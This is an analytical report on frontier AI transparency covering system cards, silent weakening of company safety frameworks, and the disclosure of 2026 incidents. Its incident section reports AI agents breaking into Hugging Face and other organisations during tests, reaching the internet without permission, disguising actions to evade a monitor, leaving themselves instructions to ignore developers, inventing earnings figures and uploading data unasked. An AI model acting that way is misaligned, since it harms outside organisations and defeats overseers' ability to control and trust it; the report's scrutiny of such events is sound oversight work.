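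In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind also confirmed that it had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before releasing it. Google could answer that the commitments set no deadline for publishing and that it did eventually publish, so the accusation is stronger as a complaint about the commitments' purpose than about their wording. Journalists noticed the missing model card within about two weeks, but the most visible political response was a letter five months later, so poor visibility was not the only reason the promise was weak.

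OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The Seoul commitments apply to frontier models, which they define by comparison with the most advanced models available, and OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a system card in the same week. A company that had to write a full card for every minor model might write worse ones for the important models. But each company decides for itself which models count as frontier. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than the models that many developers replaced with it, and without a card they had to trust OpenAI's judgement that the improvement did not matter for safety.

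xAI could not use the same argument, because it launched Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. When the card appeared six weeks after the release, it reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on some biology tests. This is exactly the kind of result that should prompt outsiders to ask about safeguards, and they learned of it only after people had been using the model since early July.

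It is debatable whether Gemini 3.5 belongs on the list. Google did publish some safety documentation for it, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), which is dated the same month as the release. According to The Decoder, the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still not publicly available that summer, so Google had no public release of it to document.

A better criticism of the Gemini 3.5 Flash card is that it gives little detail. For training data, known limitations and safety policies, it refers readers to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash. It reports some safety results only as changes from that model, and Google warns that these results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Its conclusion on severe risks relies mostly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached none of Google's capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels". Google reasons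 that Gemini 3.5 Flash is not meaningfully more capable in the relevant areas and so is unlikely to reach them either.

Google had used a simpler version of this argument before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was the less capable of the two. Retesting a weaker model would usually be a waste of effort. The argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash needs more support, because Google's own results show a large improvement over Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* web page reports that the new model scored 72.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 33.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores make Gemini 3.1 Pro a reasonable comparison, but they also make the Gemini 3 Flash card a doubtful guide to the limitations of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

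Google did run extra tests on cybersecurity, where earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold, a warning level below the critical one. It reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to it.

### Longer cards in 2026

Some system cards are now very long. The one for GPT-6 Astra runs to 28,000 words, according to *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that turns system cards into trading cards. The site covers nine companies and 28 models, 24 of which date from 2026. It includes models from Meta, Mistral and xAI, which scored low in the 2025 transparency index. Publishing some kind of card has evidently become normal, even among developers that used to disclose little.

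Length is a poor measure of disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers for the transparency index had become longer over the years, partly because companies had begun to explain why they would not answer. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google wrote a paragraph on why it would not reveal how much computing power it had used, citing trade secrets and possible security risks. In 2024, AI21 Labs described its training hardware as "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s". The company used five times as many words in 2025 to say that it had used about 1,500 processors of three types and give a rough ratio between them.

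A long system card can have the same weakness. Much of it may describe what the model does well, which the company would have advertised anyway. It may include tests that have become too easy, as OpenAI suspected of two of the biology tests in the Astra card. It may also omit the full argument for a decision, as the Astra card does by leaving out the full internal report on safeguards. Omissions are also harder to notice in several hundred pages than in seven.

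A better test would start from the company's framework, list every capability threshold it sets, and check whether the card reports a result for each one, on the released model itself, by the release date. It would also check whether the card states what score would have caused concern, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and which outsiders checked the work. The Astra card does well on several of these points. It came out with the model, reported scores beside thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, and named outside testers, including one whose results supported the opposite conclusion. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card would do badly, mainly because most of its evidence on severe risks comes from another model.

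Google's documents for its largest models have improved more than the Flash card suggests. In March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document. That November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) stated that it included more essential information than earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Framework Report*, a separate document on severe risks, explains how the company identified ways the model might help someone cause mass harm. Google drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement, and admits that the resulting estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

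The newest of these documents, from October, is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks runs to about ten pages, longer than the entire Gemini 3.5 Flash card, and covers outside testing and the possibility that the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. Other sections cover monitoring after launch and special access for trusted users. The law may partly explain this level of detail, since the European Union's code of practice calls for a safety and security report on each of a developer's most capable models.

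Readers most need detail about outside testing. After the release of Gemini 3, Mowshowitz complained that Google did not name the organisations that had tested the model. He suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. One sentence naming the testers would help readers check a company's claims more than many more pages written by the company, because readers could then ask the testers what access they had, how long they worked and whether they agree with the company's summary.

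## Can readers tell when a framework has been weakened?

Readers often can't tell that a framework has been weakened if they rely on the company's account of the revision. A company that finds a promise too burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it, and its later system cards will show no breach. Comparing the old and new texts takes time, so many readers will read only the company's changelog or blog post.

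*Silent Revision* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) measured how much those accounts leave out. Across eight revisions by six companies, the accounts did not make 64 percent of the material changes clear, and they gave no hint of 30 percent. In a larger set of twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere.

### How the study counts changes

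Zhu, who is at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve companies that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven of the companies had published at least two versions, which gave 19 revisions to study. The companies had explained them in four ways:

- For five revisions, all Anthropic's, there was a marked-up text, or redline.
- For six, the company published an itemised list of changes.
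- For four, it described the changes in prose, usually in a blog post.
- For the other four, all by xAI, there was no account of any kind.

Zhu traced twelve of these revisions line by line: the four by xAI and eight that came with a list or prose account of the changes. Zhu treated the five redlined revisions as fully disclosed, because a redline shows every change, and traced one of them separately as a check.

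The study tracks commitments, meaning any statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we will test" and "we may test" both count. Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or had moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. Zhu recorded 710 commitments across the twelve revisions.

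A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what must follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if the company strengthened it in one respect and weakened it in another.

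Zhu then classified each material change by what someone who read only the company's account would learn. A change was "announced" if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partly announced" if the account referred to the commitment, or to a recognisable group of commitments, without making the direction clear. All other changes were "silent".

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | The company's account | Zhu's verdict |
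|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Do not release" a model that reaches the high-risk threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" | The changelog states the change in those words | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework "every six months" | "At least every twelve months" | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A blog post said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partly announced |
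| OpenAI | "continue to enable external research and government access" | A discretionary clause on evaluation by third parties | None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions it | Silent |

The Google DeepMind example matters most for anyone checking whether a promise has been kept. The earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research included a number and a time period to compare the evidence with. Under the later wording, two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

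### The strict and lenient rates

Zhu calculates two versions of what the study calls the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is therefore 58/86, or 0.67, and the share not announced at all (the lenient rate) is 27/86, or 0.31.

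Anthropic had written more than 14,000 words about this revision, mainly to explain why it was loosening promises that its rivals had not made. The most important change, the end of the unconditional promise to pause, was obvious to readers. But Anthropic did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also did not connect the revision to its commitments on security audits, which had moved to a separate compliance document.

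The rates give every change equal weight, so they can make such an account look worse than it was. Losing the pause and losing the list each count once, although losing the pause mattered far more. A company could also get a good score by announcing many small changes and hiding one large one.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
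|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, trial version to version 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
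| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver, 2024 to version 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 59 to 69 percent for the overall strict rate and from 26 to 35 percent for the lenient one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 392 changes as independent when dozens of them share a single changelog.

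Itemised lists did only slightly better than prose, with strict rates of 61 and 70 percent, and with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance. Writing more did not help much either. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate, and Microsoft's 291-word account had the highest. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but this relationship nearly disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes each account had to cover.

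### Did the frameworks get weaker?

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve revisions. Of these, 230 (75 percent, with an interval of 70 to 80 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Weakening changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions, and the overall share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out.

The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes, additions 36 percent and strengthenings 16 percent. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026. Some additions may be minor, and Naver's are overcounted because only a summary of its 2024 framework is public in English. Companies usually loosened the promises they revised, but this does not establish that their frameworks became weaker overall.

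Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict measure, 70 percent were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, although some of those contained only a few strengthenings to compare. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, for example, had four strengthenings, and the gap was two percentage points.

On the lenient measure the difference almost disappears, with companies leaving out 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. They mentioned 37 percent of weakenings only vaguely, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. A typical example is "adjusting the update cadence," which is true but vague. Readers can tell from it where to look, but they have to check the framework itself to find out that the company will now review it half as often.

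### Revisions with no account, and files replaced without notice

xAI's four revisions contained 88 material changes. They do not enter the silent revision rates, because there was no account to compare with the text. This is a reasonable way to measure the quality of changelogs, but it flatters the industry. If all 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64 to 71 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 43 percent.

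Some of the changes were important. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it might do so.

xAI also removed a numerical limit on dishonesty from its framework after releasing a model that exceeded it. Under the August 2025 framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The December 2025 framework kept the limit, but in June 2026 xAI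 replaced it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk. Someone who read only the current framework would not know that it had once included a numerical limit.

Companies have also replaced framework files without changing the version label, so people who downloaded a framework at different times would have different documents with the same name. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting punctuation or the spelling of a contributor's surname. xAI removed "AISI", an abbreviation used by government AI safety institutes, from a list of organisations that had helped choose topics for its biological weapons filters. Zhu judged this change immaterial.

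Meta's was the only replacement with material changes. In a copy from March 2025, still numbered version 1.1, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models the framework covered, so that a model had to exceed the existing frontier to be covered. Meta had also changed the condition for withholding a model so that it referred to a "threat scenario" instead of a catastrophic outcome.

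Readers can see such edits only if someone saved the earlier file. Zhu took fourteen documents from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document, which now contains some of the security commitments. It still publishes a list of the changes in each version, but readers can no longer check the list against the old texts.

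### How reliable are the numbers?

The study's biggest weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude coded them first, and Zhu, who had written the rules and held the hypothesis being tested, settled the disputed cases. All the later checks also used Claude models, and agreement between related models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied, although nothing in the results suggests that Claude favoured it. Zhu published the texts, codes and reasons, so others can repeat the work.

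The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Zhu gave two further Claude models a sample of fifty commitments, 33 of which involved that second judgement. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's verdicts, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether the company had announced a change fully or only partly.

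This affects some findings more than others. The overall strict rate is fairly robust, because the two models would have produced rates of 52 and 55 percent in the sample, compared with Zhu's 58. The lenient rate, however, fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The finding that companies obscure weakenings more than strengthenings is the least robust, because it depends almost entirely on where the line is drawn between announced and partly announced.

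The result also depends on whether one counts individual commitments or whole sections. Suppose a company changes six commitments in one section and clearly announces two. Four changes are unannounced if each commitment is counted separately. When counting by section, Zhu treats the whole section as announced, because readers at least know that something in it has changed. This more generous method lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

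Nobody has made the same measurement for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high. The study does not cover the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

### Why silence does not show intent

A company may have hidden a silent change, overlooked it or thought it too small to mention. Zhu offers two explanations from research on organisations. In the first, the people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and miss changes to individual commitments. That would make strengthenings and weakenings equally easy to overlook. In the second, an organisation shows outsiders a favourable picture of itself that differs from what it does, which would make weakenings less visible than strengthenings.

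Zhu thinks the second explanation better fits the gap between weakenings and strengthenings, but does not conclude that anyone meant to deceive. People writing a changelog may simply be more enthusiastic about the new measures they designed than about the old ones they dropped. Because the gap depends so much on uncertain verdicts, the first explanation deserves more weight than Zhu gives it.

Anthropic's revision of October 2024 is hard to explain as concealment, because a company trying to hide bad news would probably not have admitted missing a deadline. In its account, Anthropic said that it had finished one round of tests three days late, listed other ways it had fallen short of its policy, and announced that it would extend the interval between tests from three months to six. Yet Zhu found no mention of a change to the original promise to pause. In 2023 the company had promised to pause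 or delay whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. Under the new text, if it could not put the next level of safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training.

A company can weaken the text of its framework without weakening its practice. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", but the councils may have gone on working as before. Either way, outsiders can no longer ask whether a particular council approved a decision.

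### People who compare the versions

Readers notice some omissions quickly. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had praised the company for updating the framework but criticised it for dropping safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it was incomplete. Zhu later confirmed that the list omits a footnote exempting many fine-tuned models from additional safety measures.

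The Midas Project, a nonprofit, does this work continuously. Its Watchtower site records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and apparent violations of those policies. Zhu describes Watchtower as the closest forerunner of the study, though the site does not calculate rates or test how consistently people would classify the edits. The project also campaigns for stricter rules. Gallagher, writing for it, argues that companies set aside any safety commitment that conflicts with releasing a model, which is a stronger claim than a log of edits can support.

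Even a journalist looking for changes to a framework can miss a public disclosure of them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, a higher level of safeguards, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped the promise without flagging this in its main version history. Obsolete later amended the article because a redline linked from the same page did discuss the change.

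Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time, because revisions need the approval of its board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After publication, it added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds. Anthropic's approval process does constrain hasty changes, but it does little for outsiders who want to know what has changed, since they have to find out from a web page and the board and trustees do not.

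### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, state whether each change strengthens or weakens it, and let readers check the list against the text. California and the European Union already require companies to explain revisions, but a general description can satisfy those rules.

Anthropic's April 2026 revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redlined one that Zhu traced, shows what such a list could add. In its note, Anthropic described two clarifications, which it said did not significantly change the policy, and "smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu counted five material changes, all visible in the redline, four of which weakened the policy. From the note alone, readers would have had only a vague indication of one change and no sign of another, which affected the internal models that a risk report has to cover.

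But the redline left readers to work out whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the framework. It also marked 15 passages, six of which contained only trivial edits. That is manageable in a small update, but in a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, a redline would mark almost every line and be of little use when readers most needed help. A list of material changes, each labelled as strengthening or weakening the framework, would serve them better. Compiling one takes judgement, though, and a company might call an important change immaterial. Zhu's coders agreed closely on what counts as material, which suggests that an auditor could catch this.

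The duty could lead some companies to promise less, because a company with many precise commitments would have a long and embarrassing list to publish at each revision, while one with a vague framework would have almost nothing to report. A less burdensome requirement would be to keep every earlier version online under its own label, since anyone could then use ordinary software to mark the changes between versions.

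A company can change how it interprets a framework without changing the text, and a list of edits would not reveal this. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Adler thought the wording was clear.

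Google faced a similar dispute that month over an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations applied to the update, then said that Google had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that it was safe to launch. Neither company had changed its framework, so comparing versions would not have alerted a reader to either dispute.

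## What do outsiders learn about incidents and unreleased models?

Outsiders usually learn about AI incidents late, and they learn little about unreleased models beyond what the developer decides to tell them. In July 2026, the public heard of the year's best-known AI incident from Hugging Face, the company under attack, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Such a model would have had no system card, so no one could have been warned that way.

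Even when a model is released, its card mostly covers the version that customers get. Developers often test dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, to see the worst the model could do. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during a test of the same kind. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A customer who knows how the public version behaves therefore knows little about the risk inside the company.

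Cards can also miss a company's everyday use of its own models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer may have a model do research or evaluate other models. A report tied to a particular release may leave out that work if it did not help produce the release.

### Who spoke first in 2026

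| Incident | Who found it | Who first made it public | How long the developer took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from July 11 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, July 16 | Ten days from the start of the attack, and about eight weeks from the first internal warning signs |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a search of old tests | Anthropic, July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
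| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | Outside researchers published the evidence | The researchers, September 4 | OpenAI confirmed it a day after they did |
| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI models, from October 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, September 16 | Up to eleven months |
| OpenAI agents misuse US government websites | OpenAI, in an internal review | OpenAI, September 25 | OpenAI did not know at the time |

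Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that a system of AI agents had carried it out but not which model the system ran on. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, on July 19. Its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

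An OpenAI team had seen some of the signs in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI admitted the lapse in its technical report, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

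The blogger Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the incident came to light partly because Hugging Face went public, and that OpenAI probably felt forced to follow. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit voluntary disclosure. OpenAI admitted its role within about a day of making the connection. The day before that admission, according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai, it had reported pausing access to a different internal model that had got around some of the company's controls and disguised its actions to evade a monitor. Because Hugging Face had already gone public, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack otherwise.

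OpenAI's first admission was incomplete. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of July, OpenAI had found that its agents had affected more outside organisations than it had reported. The full technical account followed on August 26, five weeks after the admission. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

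Other developers could learn a good deal from OpenAI's account. The company had software that monitors its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Any developer can check whether its own tests give agents a safe way to give up.

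OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its past tests for unnoticed escapes, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, as early as April, and reported this nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Without that announcement, Anthropic might have found the break-ins much later or not at all. This is the clearest case in the 2026 record of one developer's disclosure leading another to discover its own incidents.

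Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an outside supplier had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave the models internet access. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. It concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been reckless but had not tried to hide what they did. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

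Anthropic did not give politicians everything they asked for. US Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions about the break-ins on August 10. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. One of the questions was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. Anthropic could have good reasons to withhold logs, which might expose the affected organisations or their weaknesses, but those reasons would hardly apply to a count of incidents.

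CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported in August that Meta had confirmed an incident. In September, The Indian Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. By then, four leading developers had acknowledged that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and all four had done so after Hugging Face spoke.

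The wiki incident shows that whether outsiders learn of an incident can depend on luck when there is no alert victim. The site, for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so few people were likely to notice when OpenAI's agents began writing there. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on September 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. The researchers would have had far less evidence if the agents had chosen a site that kept no edit history.

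### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI published its new disclosure rules on September 16, together with reports on six further incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for reporting these cases. OpenAI promises to publicly report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

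Most of the six incidents would be hard for outsiders to detect. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family left itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model made up earnings figures when it could not find the data. Twice, models uploaded data to public websites without asking the user. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. Several of OpenAI's cases are of this kind, and companies face little outside pressure to report such events.

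OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. But Fried and Sabin report that the earliest took place in October, eleven months before the announcement. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the older cases only in the spring of 2026 or later. If so, much of the delay came from failing to look for them, and a publishing deadline would not have shortened that part.

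The deadlines are weakest in the cases where the public has the most at stake. OpenAI generally expects to put complex cases involving third parties on the slow track, and the attack on Hugging Face was such a case. OpenAI can issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, as it in effect did in July, but it does not have to. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details. The process starts only when somebody flags a case, so the team that saw the warning signs in May could have waited until July to flag them without missing a deadline.

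The rules are still better than none, because an employee can now point to a written promise when colleagues want to delay a report. Outsiders could use the rules too if each report gave the case's track and the date someone flagged it. Without that date, they cannot tell whether a report was late.

Nine days after publishing the rules, OpenAI announced that an internal review had found its agents interacting with US government websites in "unexpected ways". The sites included two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and one with census data (Ruskin, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*). The incidents, one of which involved the Department of Education, had happened without the company's knowledge. Although OpenAI found and announced this problem itself, Sam Altman conceded that the company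 had reported AI incidents more slowly than it wanted to (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*).

Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, however, that OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But those reports go to the authorities, and a dormant wiki full of messages fits none of the code's categories well. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events either. The public therefore depends largely on developers' own rules to learn about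 misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm.

### What developers could disclose about internal models

Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. To judge the risk beforehand, outsiders would need to know which models a company uses internally and what it lets them do. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures in four categories, focusing on models that do sensitive work for the developer, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining its computer systems.

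| Category | What the developer would disclose | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on tests of AI research and coding; their share of the company's computing | Outsiders could see a jump in ability before a release | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | Outsiders could judge how far an error might spread | The company reveals its working methods and may attract criticism |
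| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; results of tests for misalignment | Outside experts could find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what the company will do if a model misbehaves; how often it reviews its rules | Outsiders could judge whether the company is prepared, and how much power its insiders have | The company may avoid examining itself closely, and rivals may cite its weaknesses to excuse their own |

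Charnock and colleagues propose limiting most of the dangers of disclosure by having companies publish a summary and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted reviewers. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they use their models. For a company unwilling to answer every question, they pick out four that should be little burden to answer: which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the work on its training systems is reviewed by human experts.

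The case for sharing details of safeguards privately is strong. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He needed access to do this, and publishing the same details would have helped attackers too. A public summary is still useful because it gives outsiders a statement they can later compare with what comes to light.

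The proposal is less convincing on whether reports would be honest. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report about models they cannot use, but argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would remain on record. That record deters a company only if it expects the truth to come out. A company could also publish a false report in good faith, since OpenAI took nearly two months to understand what its agents had begun doing in May.

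Regular reports on internal deployment might not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was training and testing the model rather than using it to do the company's research. Such reports would therefore complement incident reports but could not replace them.

### Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic's risk report of August 14 is an example of regular disclosure about internal models. The company revealed that it had built two models more capable than Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Its staff use Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in April. The company told Axios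 that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

These statements answer some of the questions about capabilities and usage on Charnock and colleagues' list. Without the report, customers would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic's staff were working with something better than the models on sale. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent break-ins as one reason.

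The report also revealed an older failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its filters against biological weapons to 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The fault was in how the company ran its models, so a reader of any one model's system card could easily have missed it. Anthropic had publicly described the filters since introducing them in May 2025, and for eleven months its account was less complete than it seemed.

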